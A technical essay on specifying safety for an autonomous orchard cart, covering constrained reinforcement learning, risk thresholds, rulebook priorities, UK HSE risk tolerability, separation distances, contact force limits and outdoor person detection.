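*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the Lagrangian method to a vision-language-action model. The simulated robot had to find, pick up and fetch objects in homes drawn from 150,000 computer-generated interiors. The team made sure the scenes contained narrow corners, obstacles that slip out of the camera's view, fragile things packed close together, objects balanced on an edge, and dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. Each violation added 1 to the cost. The team set the cost limit at 20% of the cost that a comparable model reached when trained only for the task.

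In the table, each cell gives the success rate and the average cost per attempt.

| Task | Trained for the task only | Fixed penalty for violations | Trained under a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 86.5%, cost 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 |
| Fetch an object | 60.5%, cost 43.4 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

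Overall, training under a limit cut the safety cost by 83.58% compared with training for the task only, and raised the success rate by 3.85%. The fixed penalty did worse on both measures in every task. It is surprising that the limit did not reduce task success. A likely reason is that the task-only model's attempts with high safety cost tended to be its failures, so a robot that stopped bumping into furniture also finished more often. An orchard cart may succeed less often under a limit, because waiting for pickers takes time.

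When Zhang and colleagues set tasks that the robot could not complete, the model trained under a limit had an average cost of 2.20, compared with 71.68 for the model trained only on the task. Much of the higher cost came from repeated collisions. A stuck cart should likewise stop instead of thrashing about. When the team repeated the training in plain single rooms without the built-in hazards, the cost in the object-finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0, although the limit worked in the same way. The cart's simulator therefore has to contain ladders, crouching pickers and children.

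None of the five built-in hazards involves hurting a person, and the limit was based on another model's record rather than a judgement about how much harm is tolerable. An average of 1.9 violations per attempt may be acceptable when a robot bumps into furniture, but it would be clearly unacceptable when a robot hits pickers. The evidence from real hardware is a demonstration in which a two-armed robot picked up objects and avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation.

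In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) tested the same method in five simulated settings, counting an attempt as successful only if the robot reached its goal without any violations. Success on this stricter measure ranged from 22% to 59%. They point out that the limit applies to an average over many attempts, so a policy can satisfy it even if some attempts go badly wrong.

Their alternative trains a second network to estimate whether the robot can still avoid a violation in each situation. Training then pursues only the task in situations where a violation is avoidable, and only safety in the rest. The share of attempts that succeeded without a violation rose in every setting, to between 32% and 68%, but about a third of attempts still failed or broke a rule in the best setting.

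*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reaches a similar conclusion about constrained training in general. Such training does not guarantee safety on any particular run, and approximation and sampling errors can push even the average across runs over its limit. It is still useful in practice because a policy trained this way proposes fewer unsafe actions, which leaves less for a shield to correct.

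### Rare and severe harm

An average also doesn't show whether harm is frequent and minor or rare and severe. Version A of the cart might bump somebody lightly once in 100 rows, with a harm score of 1. Version B might crush somebody once in 10,000 rows, with a harm score of 100, and otherwise touch nobody. Both average 0.01 per row, so any limit on expected harm would allow both versions or neither.

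A designer could instead limit the probability of harm, written P(harm in a row) ≤ δ. Another option is to limit value at risk, the level that harm exceeds in only a chosen fraction of cases. Conditional value at risk is the average harm in those cases. The table applies these measures to both carts, using the worst 1 in 1,000 rows.

| Measure | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per row | 0.01 | 0.01 |
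| Probability of any harm | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Value at risk | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional value at risk | 1 | 10 |
| Worst case | 1 | 100 |

Value at risk is zero for version B because the crushing is rarer than 1 in 1,000, and a safety measure should not leave out such a severe harm. Conditional value at risk includes the crushing because it covers the worst ten rows in 10,000, one of which has a harm score of 100. But the result depends on the scores, so someone who rates a crushing as 1,000 times worse than a bump will get a different figure. For the cart, it is easier to set one limit on the probability of serious injury and a looser one on the probability of light contact, because nobody then has to decide how much worse one is than the other.

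### Strict priority and the problem of zero risk

When a robot cannot meet all its limits at once, a strict priority order determines which ones it should put first. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, set out such an order for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities between them. Each rule is a function that scores how badly an outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more, there is a higher-priority rule that *x* violates less. When every rule has its own rank, the top rule decides, and the next rule matters only in a tie. If preventing injury ranks above harvesting, no amount of fruit can justify injuring a picker.

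A rulebook does not classify any outcome as infeasible. If every option is bad, the robot takes the least bad one, so the rules must measure how bad each violation is. If a rule scores 1 for any collision and 0 otherwise, braking does not improve the cart's score once a collision is certain. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring a collision by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 1.5 to 0.75 m/s before an unavoidable impact reduces the cart's kinetic energy to a quarter.

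One of their examples does not suit an orchard. It gives higher priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault than to avoiding those that somebody else causes. A picker who steps backwards into the cart's path without looking may be at fault in some legal sense, but would be hurt just as badly as if the cart were at fault.

Strict priority fails if the top rule is to minimise the risk to people. A moving cart always poses some risk, and a parked one poses less, though somebody may still trip over it. A cart following this rule therefore stays parked and leaves the fruit in the field. The lower rules almost never change this, because they only break ties and two policies almost never have exactly the same risk.

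A threshold solves this problem. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, gives each rule *i* a measure of risk, such as an expected value or a conditional value at risk, and a largest acceptable value τᵢ. If qᵢ(π) is the risk of policy π under that rule, the policies compete on the excess:

eᵢ(π) = max(qᵢ(π) − τᵢ, 0)

All policies at or below the threshold have zero excess, so they tie and are ranked by the next rule. If every policy exceeds the threshold, the one with the smallest excess ranks first. Wongpiromsarn tested the method on a simulated car merging onto a highway, with rules about collisions, forcing the cars behind to brake, keeping headway, and comfort.

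A drawback of the threshold is that it gives the same safety ranking to a policy that barely meets it and one that is a hundred times safer. The riskier policy then ranks higher overall if it saves a second per row. Safety regulators usually expect more than barely meeting a threshold.

### How much risk is tolerable, and who decides

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes three criteria regulators use to judge risk. An equity-based criterion gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, usually by setting a maximum risk. A utility-based criterion compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. A technology-based criterion requires the best available controls, whatever the circumstances. The maximum risk resembles a constraint, and the cost comparison resembles a weighted penalty. Comparing costs puts no upper bound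 on risk, and a strict limit may be based on unrealistic worst cases.

The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divides risks into three bands. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is unacceptable whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. A yearly risk below 1 in a million for either group is broadly acceptable, and inspectors do not usually ask for further reductions. In between, people tolerate the risk for the sake of its benefits, provided it is as low as reasonably practicable. HSE presents these figures as guidelines to be applied with common sense.

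A rulebook with a single threshold covers only the upper boundary. To cover the region in between, the specification needs another, lower-ranked rule that keeps reducing the risk to people and states a generous amount of property damage or lost task performance to accept for each reduction.

HSE's upper boundary, a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per year, is far too lax for one machine. HSE's *126 workers died in work-related incidents in 2025/26* gives a death rate of 8.09 per 100,000 workers in agriculture, forestry and fishing, or about 1 in 12,400. That is the highest rate of any main industry, and the rate across all industries is 0.37 per 100,000. A cart that exposed each picker to a 1 in 1,000 risk would be about twelve times as dangerous as all the hazards of an average job in that sector combined.

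Suppose the manufacturer lets the cart add 1 in 100,000 to each picker's yearly risk of death, about an eighth of the existing risk. With ten pickers, that means one death in 10,000 years. If one strike in a hundred is fatal, the cart may strike one person in 100 years, or in five million rows. The reward with the penalty of −1,000 allowed 5,000 times as many strikes. The share of fatal strikes is a guess, and accident records offer little help, so a careful manufacturer would try several values. The limit should also hold for the most exposed picker, since an average over ten people could hide the higher risk to one who works beside the cart all day.

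The manufacturer has to propose this figure because it carries out the risk assessment, but it should not settle the figure alone. The manufacturer and the farmer profit from a faster cart, while the pickers suffer the injuries. HSE holds whoever creates a risk responsible for controlling it, expects employers to involve workers and their safety representatives, and says that whether a risk is tolerable depends on society's values as well as on calculation. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends both cost-benefit analysis and explicit steps to learn what worries the public and why. A figure in an industry standard would be better than one from each manufacturer, because companies could not then compete by quietly accepting more risk.

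Public concern sometimes influences regulation more than the measured risk does. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for companies that run such activities, even though the record showed a low risk of death. The public expected a very high standard of care for the young. A cart that killed a visiting child would probably provoke a similar reaction, and children do die on farms. HSE counted 29 deaths in agriculture, forestry and fishing in 2025/26, including seven members of the public, three of them children.

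Visitors from the farm shop gain little from the cart and have not agreed to work beside it, which justifies the stricter limit that HSE applies to the public. The cart cannot reliably tell a visitor from a picker, so the farmer should either keep visitors out of the rows or apply the stricter limit to everyone. The cart should not rank people by age. HSE notes that there is no general agreement on how to weigh a child's death against an elderly person's.

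A manufacturer that meets the limit must still take ordinary precautions. HSE expects good practice regardless of the estimated risk, so a moving part needs its guard even if the machine runs only briefly. The cart keeps its contact bumper and emergency stop even if its calculated risk is tiny. This is sensible because the calculation may be wrong.

### Property, crops, animals and the robot

Once the cart meets its limits for people, other harms can influence what it does. Knox and colleagues warn against using one collision penalty for every kind of harm. If the reward also penalizes repairs to the vehicle, it counts some of the damage twice. They suggest separate terms for harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and the vehicle's own repairs. People and animals also need to be treated separately, or the cart might endanger a picker to save several sheep.

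It also helps to separate repairable damage from irreversible damage. Teaching material from the Open University lists reversible consequences among the features that make a risk more acceptable to people. Repairable damage also gives the designer a chance to correct mistakes. If the penalty for breaking irrigation pipes is too low, the farmer will notice the broken pipes and ask for a higher one, but if the penalty for damaging an eighty-year-old pear tree is too low, the tree will be lost before anyone raises it.

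For the cart, this leads to the following order:

1. Serious injury to a person, with the limit of one strike in five million rows.
2. Light contact with a person, with a looser limit of its own.
3. Death or injury of domestic animals, such as the sheepdog or a grazing ewe.
4. Damage that nobody can undo, such as a felled old tree or a crushed nest.
5. The task, repairable damage and wear on the cart, all priced in money.

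Only the last level uses weighted penalties, which suit it because the owner of a broken pipe can be paid its full value. Knox and colleagues propose money as the unit for a whole driving reward, and it works best where what is at stake has a market price. If a finished row is worth €2 and a pipe costs €90 to replace, the cart should accept a delay that loses up to 45 rows to spare the pipe. If brushing through a branch ruins €1 worth of fruit and the detour takes €0.50 worth of time, the cart takes the detour.

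How much property damage to allow is a design choice. A cart forbidden to touch any leaf cannot enter an orchard row, so the specification might permit contact with leaves and thin twigs but not with fruiting branches. The farmer can consent to such damage to the orchard's own trees, but not to damage to a neighbour's fence along the last row.

Damage to the robot should rank last. The cart should drive into a ditch rather than hit a picker or a dog. But damage to the cart or to property can also endanger people, and that danger should rank first. A dented panel only needs repair, while a punctured battery may start a fire, and a broken pipe can turn the row to mud, on which the cart needs longer to stop.

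The middle of the ranking is open to dispute. Some farmers would rank a sheepdog's life above a picker's grazed elbow, and no experiment can show that they are wrong. Limits on the risk to people make this disagreement matter somewhat less, because the cart can spare the dog whenever it stays within them. For example, it may brake hard for a hare if nobody is close behind, but it may not swerve towards a ladder.

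### When the cart cannot tell what is in its way

A priority order is of little use if the cart misidentifies the objects in its path. Suppose its detector gives an object in the grass a 98% chance of being a sack and a 2% chance of being a person. Software that acts on the most likely label would drive over it. If the cart met ten such objects a day and drove over all of them, it would strike a person every five days on average, as often as the faulty reward allowed. Under the limit of one strike in five million rows, a single 2% risk of striking a person uses up the allowance for 100,000 rows, or two years of work.

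The cart should therefore treat the object as a person until it has better evidence. HSE similarly advises that, under uncertainty, a precautionary approach may require more attention to a harm's consequences than to its likelihood.

Looking again helps less than one might hope. Suppose a view from a different angle reveals 95% of people and mistakes 5% of sacks for people. If it finds no person, the probability falls to

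(0.02 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.1%

Driving over the object would still use up 27 working days of the allowance. The calculation also assumes that the two views fail independently, but leaves that hide a person from one camera may well hide them from the other. Even after the second look, the cart should go around the object, leaving as much room as it would for a person, or wait until somebody has checked it.

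Slowing down as a precaution takes only a few seconds and gives the sensors more time. But if the cart halts at every tuft of grass, the farmer may look for a way to override the precaution. The specification should therefore require a graded response. The designer also has to check that about one in fifty of the objects labeled "2%" really are people. The percentages in the table are illustrative.

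| Object | Confidence | Required action |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 10% or more | Brake at once and stay stopped until the person has moved away or a supervisor confirms a clear route |
| Unidentified object that could be a person | Any chance below 10%, including 2% | Slow down enough to stop short of it, look from another angle, then go around it with the room a person would need; if there is no room, stop and call somebody |
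| Sheepdog or ewe | 10% or more, with no sign of a person | Brake and wait; never swerve towards people |
| Hare, nest or old tree | 10% or more, with no sign of a person | Brake or go around, provided this endangers no person or domestic animal |
| Sack, crate or irrigation pipe | Somebody on the spot has confirmed what it is | Compare the cost of the damage with the cost of the delay, and choose the cheaper |
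| Leaves and thin twigs across the row | A different kind of sensor finds nothing solid behind them | Drive through at reduced speed |
| Anything, when sun or mud has blinded the sensors | None | Stop and call somebody |

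## Setting distances, speeds and contact limits

An instruction such as "brake at once" protects a picker only if the cart brakes early enough, so the specification must state how far from a person the cart must start braking at each speed. Engineers can set safe limits in two ways. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot stops before anyone can touch it. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but too gently to hurt them. Both methods were developed for factory robot arms, and a cart weighing several hundred kilograms can seldom use the second.

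### The protective separation distance

The protective separation distance is the smallest gap between robot and person at which the robot can still stop before contact. Faroni, Beschi and Pedrocchi (2022), in *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation*, give a compact form of the rule in ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people:

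Sₚ = vₕ(tᵣ + v/a) + v·tᵣ + v²/2a + C

Here *v* is the robot's speed, *a* its braking deceleration and tᵣ its reaction time. The first term is the distance the person covers by walking straight at the robot while it reacts and brakes. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (Escaida Navarro, Mühlbacher-Karrer and colleagues, 2021) gives vₕ as 1.6 m/s if the robot does not measure the person's speed. The second term is how far the robot travels before it starts braking, and the third is its braking distance.

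The last term, *C*, combines the intrusion distance with allowances for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The intrusion distance is how far an arm or leg can reach into the monitored area before the sensor registers it. With *C* set to 0.5 m, the cart at its top speed of 1.5 m/s needs the following distances.

| Term | Dry ground | Wet grass |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking, 1.6 m/s for 1.5 s or 2.5 s | 2.40 m | 4.00 m |
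| Cart rolling before the brakes take hold | 0.75 m | 0.75 m |
| Cart braking | 0.75 m | 1.50 m |
| Intrusion and position errors | 0.50 m | 0.50 m |
| Protective separation distance | 4.40 m | 6.75 m |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of each total. Wet grass adds 0.75 m to the braking distance and a second to the stopping time, during which the person walks another 1.6 m. Slow software adds distance for the same reason. If a learned detector waits for a few more images before it reports a person, every extra tenth of a second adds 0.31 m.

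Robot arms need much less room because they stop quickly. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, calculated a distance of 1.17 m for an arm moving at up to 1 m/s, which reacted in 0.1 s and stopped in another 0.43 s. Escaida Navarro and colleagues give an example of 0.236 m for a faster arm, before any allowance for intrusion or for errors in locating the person. Using either figure in the cart's specification would leave pickers almost no protection.

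### The permitted speed at a given distance

Solving the same equation for *v* gives the highest speed at which the robot can still stop in time when a person is at distance *S*:

v = √(vₕ² + (a·tᵣ)² + 2a(S − C)) − a·tᵣ − vₕ

| Distance to the person | Dry ground | Wet grass |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 m or less | 0 | 0 |
| 2 m | 0.41 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| 3 m | 0.91 m/s | 0.56 m/s |
| 4 m | 1.34 m/s | 0.84 m/s |
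| 5 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.10 m/s |
| 6.75 m or more | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |

The cart has to stand still whenever somebody is within 1.3 m, because the person could walk 0.8 m during the reaction time and the allowances take up the other 0.5 m. Better brakes would not shorten this distance. The cart can therefore drive past a picker only if the row leaves at least 1.3 m between them, and many rows are too narrow. Unless the cart can measure its wheels' grip, it should use the wet figures whenever the grass might be wet.

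A simpler rule may be easier for a safety assessor to check. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes factory cells where the speed rises in a straight line from zero at an inner boundary to full speed at an outer one. For the cart on dry ground, the line would run from 1.3 m to 4.4 m. It always stays below the permitted speed (at 3 m it gives 0.82 m/s instead of 0.91 m/s), so the simplification is safe.

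A large protective zone lets a robot move fast, but more people walk into it and stop the robot, many of them only passing by. Bajrami and colleagues recorded where people walked around two factory cells over several shifts. They used the recordings to count the stops that zones of different sizes would have caused, then chose the size that minimized the total time lost to stops and slow movement. In one cell the distance fell from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, and productivity across the two cells rose by 9% on average. A farmer could do the same with a week of recordings from the harvest, but pickers move to new rows every day, so last week's pattern may not hold. The method changes only the cart's planned speed, and the formula still sets the distance required at any given speed.

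### Slopes, running children and people behind trees

The figures so far assume level ground. On a 5% downhill gradient, gravity reduces the deceleration by about 0.49 m/s². On dry ground this leaves 1.01 m/s² and lengthens the protective separation distance from 4.4 m to 5.5 m. On wet grass it leaves only 0.26 m/s², and the distance grows from 6.75 m to 15.6 m. To keep the distance at 6.75 m on that slope, the cart would have to slow to 0.68 m/s. On wet slopes steeper than about 7.7%, the brakes could not stop the cart, so the specification has to prohibit it from descending them.

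A child may run at 4 m/s rather than walk, and the cart would then need a distance of 8 m on dry ground and 12.75 m on wet grass. If the specification assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s and a child starts running towards the cart from 4.4 m away, they meet after about 0.8 s, while the cart is still rolling at roughly 1 m/s. The specification should therefore use a running speed if the farmer cannot keep children out of the rows. No distance can prevent somebody from running into a cart that has already stopped. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) use a similar case in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* to argue that safety depends on the surroundings and on what people do, as well as on the robot.

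Hidden people are a bigger problem than fast ones, because the cart can only react to somebody it has detected. If a person could be standing unseen behind a trunk 2 m away, the cart should drive as if somebody were there, at 0.41 m/s on dry ground. A 100 m row then takes four minutes instead of 67 seconds. If the nearest hiding place is within 1.3 m of the cart's path, as in most orchards, the formula does not allow the cart to move.

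The farm therefore has to deal with places where a person could be hidden from the cart. It can cut the lower branches and tall grass, mount cameras that look into the row from the other side, or send the cart only down rows that the pickers have left. The ends of rows need particular care. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) is about a robot that treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light. An earlier hazard analysis found that the robot's riskiest situation was a person approaching unnoticed from the side while it changed rows.

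### Allowing gentle contact

A robot that stops whenever somebody comes near gets little done in a crowded workplace. Power and force limiting allows contact as long as the force, pressure or energy stays below a limit for the body part the robot touches.

Zanella and colleagues derive the permitted speed step by step. They treat the robot as a mass *m*ᵣ, the body part as a mass *m*ₕ, and the tissue between them as a spring of stiffness *k*. On contact the spring compresses and the body part speeds up, until both masses move at the same speed. At that moment the compression is greatest, and the spring holds the energy ½μv², where *v* is the relative speed just before contact and

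μ = *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ / (*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ)

A spring compressed by a force *F* holds F²/2k. If *F* is the largest tolerable force, setting the two energies equal gives

v = F / √(kμ)

Svarny and colleagues calculated a speed limit for a robot arm that might hit a person's chest. They assumed masses of 40 kg for the moving part of the person and 12 kg for the arm, a stiffness of 25,000 N/m, and a force limit of 240 N on one square centimetre. This gave a speed limit of 0.50 m/s, and they ran the arm at 0.42 m/s. Soft padding that spreads the contact over a larger area would raise the force limit, because the underlying tolerance is a pressure.

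This calculation applies to a free impact, in which the person can move away with the blow. In a clamping contact, the robot traps the body part against something solid, such as a tree trunk. The body part cannot move, so the tissue must absorb all of the robot's energy, and μ equals *m*ᵣ. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 does not model this difference. It distinguishes only brief from sustained contact, and allows at least twice the force when the contact lasts less than half a second.

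For a light arm the omission makes little difference, since the same figures give 0.44 m/s for a clamped chest instead of 0.50 m/s. If the empty cart weighs 400 kg, however, the speed limit is 0.25 m/s for a free impact on the chest but only 0.08 m/s for a clamping one. With the stricter limit for sustained pressure, which Zanella and colleagues recommend for clamping, the speed falls to 0.04 m/s. At that speed the cart would need more than 40 minutes to travel a 100 m row.

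### The experiments behind the limits

Most of the force and pressure limits come from a project at the University of Mainz. According to Zanella and colleagues, the researchers pressed a measuring device slowly against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. Pain is a cautious criterion because it normally begins before injury. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 kept the resulting limits unchanged.

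Later experiments suggest that contact limits are less certain than a table of them implies. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* measured when impacts began to hurt 37 volunteers, and its results differed considerably from those of similar studies because the studies used different contact conditions. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* reports that pain thresholds vary even within a small area of skin, so a limit may hold only for the exact spots tested.

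The volunteers were also a narrow group. Han, Park and colleagues (2022) tested 40 healthy men in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, and Park, Han and colleagues (2019) tested 90 Korean men in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*. A child from the farm shop or a picker in her sixties may tolerate less.

Researchers can't ethically hit volunteers with sharp edges, so they use pigs' feet, whose skin resembles that of human hands. To study clamped hands, Kirschner (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, dropped weights of 0.5 to 8 kg on dew claws, the pig's small side toes, at 0.2 to 2 m/s. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) instead used two pendulums, one representing the robot and the other an arm that could swing away.

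Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, extended the pendulum tests to glancing blows. They ran 1,080 impacts at 1 to 2 m/s with a wedge, an edge and a thin metal sheet, using moving masses of up to 9.5 kg. The impacts caused 409 imprints, 107 cuts, 50 abrasions and 7 tendon injuries. Injuries were more likely when the blow was closer to perpendicular, at 19% for 70° and 11% for 45°. The edge broke the skin at 0.78 J, the sheet at just over 1.1 J and the wedge at about 2.7 J. Fully perpendicular blows broke the skin at less than half the energy, so Kirschner and colleagues recommend basing the limits on perpendicular blows.

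*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) combines the blunt-contact limits in a draft of ISO 10218-2 with results from the first two pig studies. The table shows some of the resulting energy limits. For comparison, a 100 g apple dropped from one metre lands with about 1 J.

| Body part | Blunt surface | Sharp edge, free | Sharp edge, clamped |
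|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 J | 0.375 J | 0.02 J |
| Upper arm | 1.5 J | 0.2 J | 0.02 J |
| Chest | 1.6 J | 0.2 J | 0.02 J |
| Face | 0.11 J | 0.11 J | 0.02 J |

A hand that can swing away from an edge tolerates almost twenty times as much energy as a clamped one. The figures for edges are rough estimates because they come from tests on pigs' feet, even those for the chest. The only exception is the limit for free impact on the face, which comes from the draft standard. Kirschner and colleagues add that their thresholds do not rule out injury, and that the edge occasionally cut the skin even in their gentlest tests. The thresholds also do not transfer directly to a cart, because they are based on the total energy of a pendulum weighing a few kilograms, whereas most of a heavy cart's energy would never enter a hand that was free to move.

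### Why a heavy cart can seldom rely on contact limits

At top speed the 400 kg cart carries 450 J, about 280 times the limit for a blunt blow to the chest. In a free impact the chest would absorb roughly 41 J of this, still 26 times the limit. The permitted 0.25 m/s is a relative speed, so a picker who walks into a slow-moving cart at 1.6 m/s exceeds it. Thumm and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that people do not actively walk into a harmful contact, which is reasonable at a workbench but less so among trees.

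The draft of ISO 10218-2 offers a simpler rule, a reduced-speed mode that treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. Thumm and colleagues object that heavy robots exceed the force limits at this speed and that sharp parts can still cut. The cart, for example, carries 12.5 J at 0.25 m/s, which is eight times the limit for a chest clamped against a tree and 25 times the limit for a hand.

The standard's estimate of a robot's mass causes a further error. The estimate is half the mass of the moving parts plus the load, because the parts of an arm near its base hardly move. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) criticises the estimate as often far too high for arms. Zanella and colleagues agree that it is usually too cautious, but warn that in some arm positions it is too low and permits a dangerous speed. For a cart it is always too low, because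 the whole machine moves at the same speed. Halving the cart's 400 kg raises the permitted speed by only 4% for a free impact, but by 41% for clamping. The specification should therefore use the cart's full mass, including the fruit.

A cart would also hit people in some of the worst places. A standing person's legs cannot recoil, so ISO/TS 15066 assigns them the full body mass of 75 kg. For tissue with the same stiffness and tolerance as the chest, this lowers the speed limit for a free impact from 0.25 to 0.19 m/s. When a picker crouches, the head drops to bumper height, and Svarny and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 does not allow a moving robot to touch the head.

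A heavy machine can also push people over. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a service robot into child and adult dummies at 3.1 m/s. They estimated that the child had a 50% risk of serious injury to the chest, 20% to the neck and 14% to the head, and that the adult had a 33% risk of a broken shin. Both could also suffer severe head injuries when they hit the ground, and limits on contact force do not cover those injuries.

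In their simulations, the risk of serious injury from the impact is below 5% if the relative speed stays under 1.5 m/s. That is the cart's top speed, so if a picker walks towards the cart while it is moving at full speed, their relative speed will exceed the threshold. A 5% risk of serious injury is also a much looser standard than the contact limits, which aim to prevent even the onset of pain.

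Contact limits are still useful as a last layer of protection. Suppose the cart has a soft bumper that triggers the brakes within 0.1 s of touching something. From 0.25 m/s, the cart stops within 5 cm on dry ground and 7 cm on wet grass, so a bumper 10 cm deep could absorb the movement if the foam is soft enough. From 1.5 m/s, the bumper would have to be 0.9 m deep on dry ground and 1.65 m on wet grass. The cart should therefore rely on keeping its distance, with the bumper as a backup when it is moving slowly and the sensors have missed somebody.

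### What each sensor can detect outdoors

The cart cannot enforce a separation distance of 6.75 m if it first detects people at 4 m. Every kind of sensor works less well in some conditions common on farms.

| Sensor | What it measures | Where it has trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner or lidar | Distance, from the time a light pulse takes to return | Rain, fog and dust scatter the light; leaves block it |
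| Camera | Colour and shape | Low sun, darkness, mud on the lens, clothing that blends into foliage |
| Thermal camera | Heat radiation | Hot days, when the ground and leaves are about as warm as a person; leaves still block the view |
| Radar | Distance and movement, from radio waves | Coarse images; ladders, wires and wet leaves produce strong echoes that can hide a person |

Combining sensors can cover some of these weaknesses. A thermal camera detects a picker at dusk whom an ordinary camera would miss, and radar still works in dust that blocks a laser. But thick foliage hides people from several sensors at once, so a second viewpoint, such as a camera at the far end of the row, may help more than a fourth sensor on the front of the cart.

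Capacitive sensors are well suited to protecting somebody who is cleaning the cart. They generate a weak electric field and detect a hand or leg that disturbs it. Escaida Navarro and colleagues explain that these sensors detect people reliably, and that designers can make them largely insensitive to dirt and condensation. Their range is typically about half a metre, which is too short to stop a moving cart in time, but sensors around the wheels could keep a stationary cart from starting while somebody is pulling out twigs.

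### Safety-rated scanners and learned detectors

A safety-rated laser scanner sweeps a beam through a flat plane and stops the machine when it detects anything inside a set area, whether or not it is a person. Its performance level (PL) covers faults in the device, but does not show that the beam will reach a person on uneven ground.

In an orchard, the cart's scanner might often miss a person or stop the cart unnecessarily. Suppose the scanner sits 20 cm above the ground. If a bump tips the cart forward by 3°, the beam hits the ground 3.8 m ahead and the cart stops. If the cart tips backward by 3°, the beam is 43 cm above the ground at a distance of 4.4 m, too high to detect somebody lying in the grass. Even when the cart is level, a picker on a ladder is above the beam, and the scanner can detect only the ladder's thin legs.

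A learned detector can pick out a person from a camera image or a three-dimensional lidar scan and ignore branches, but engineers cannot calculate a PL for it. It usually gives each detection a confidence score, and the designer chooses the minimum score to accept. Svarny and colleagues discarded detections below 0.6, a threshold they found by running the detector on a scene with no person in it. This is a sensible way to prevent false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many detections of real people the threshold would discard. For the cart, the designer should set the threshold using images of half-hidden pickers and accept the extra stops.

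The two kinds of sensor can work together. Bajrami and colleagues kept their camera system out of the safety chain, so its mistakes could only lead to a poor recommendation, and a certified scanner still stopped the robot. The cart could similarly use a learned detector to slow down early for people at a distance and a certified scanner to stop for anything close. The detector could then make the cart more cautious but never less. The cart would still depend on the detector for people beyond the scanner's field or outside its plane.

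Standards give little help in choosing these values. ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), the final draft of the part on obstacle protection, has annexes on sensor technologies, warning zones and detection performance. All three are informative, meaning they offer guidance but set no requirements.

### Measured detection performance

Few researchers have measured how well a ground robot detects people in an orchard. Bell (2019), in *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination*, did so for a large mobile robot in New Zealand. Bell's risk assessment concluded that the robot's safety functions needed performance level (PL) d or e, depending on how much untrained people interacted with it. The most robust detection method Bell tested used lidar to pick up the strong reflection from high-visibility vests. Within 4 m, it detected everyone wearing a vest and raised no false alarms.

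That range is slightly too short for the orchard cart at full speed. The cart needs 4.4 m on dry ground, so if it first detects someone at 4 m, it would have to drive at no more than 1.34 m/s, or 0.84 m/s on wet grass. A farmer can require pickers to wear vests, but visitors from the farm shop will not have them, and a picker's arms or a full fruit bag may cover the reflective strips. How much a perfect score proves also depends on the number of trials. If the detector misses no one in 300 independent encounters, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than 1 in 100.

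Newer measurements come from forests. *Viking Hill Dataset* (2026) compared how well a camera, a lidar and a radar, each with its own neural network, detected tree trunks. Trunks stand still and look different from people, so the figures cannot be used as miss rates for pickers, but they show how vegetation affects each sensor. Within 10 m, the camera missed 2.7% of the trunks in low vegetation and 10% in high vegetation. In an orchard, the miss rate could rise similarly as the grass grows from April to August, even if nobody modifies the cart.

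The comparison also tests whether one sensor can detect what another misses. On trunks that the camera had missed, the lidar network typically labelled 87% of its points correctly in low vegetation and 88% in high vegetation, about as many as on trunks that the camera had found. The radar network's figure fell from 84% on trunks that the camera had found to 3% on missed trunks in low vegetation and 29% in high vegetation. In this forest, the lidar could therefore back up the camera, while the radar tended to fail on the same trunks as the camera. Multiplying the miss rates of camera and radar as if they were independent would greatly underestimate how often both miss the same trunk.

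The camera's performance dropped quickly beyond 10 m because its training images had labels only for trunks up to that distance. The lidar's performance declined more slowly and reached its limit at 20 to 30 m. The cart's detector needs training images of people at every distance in the specification, including the 15.6 m for a wet slope.

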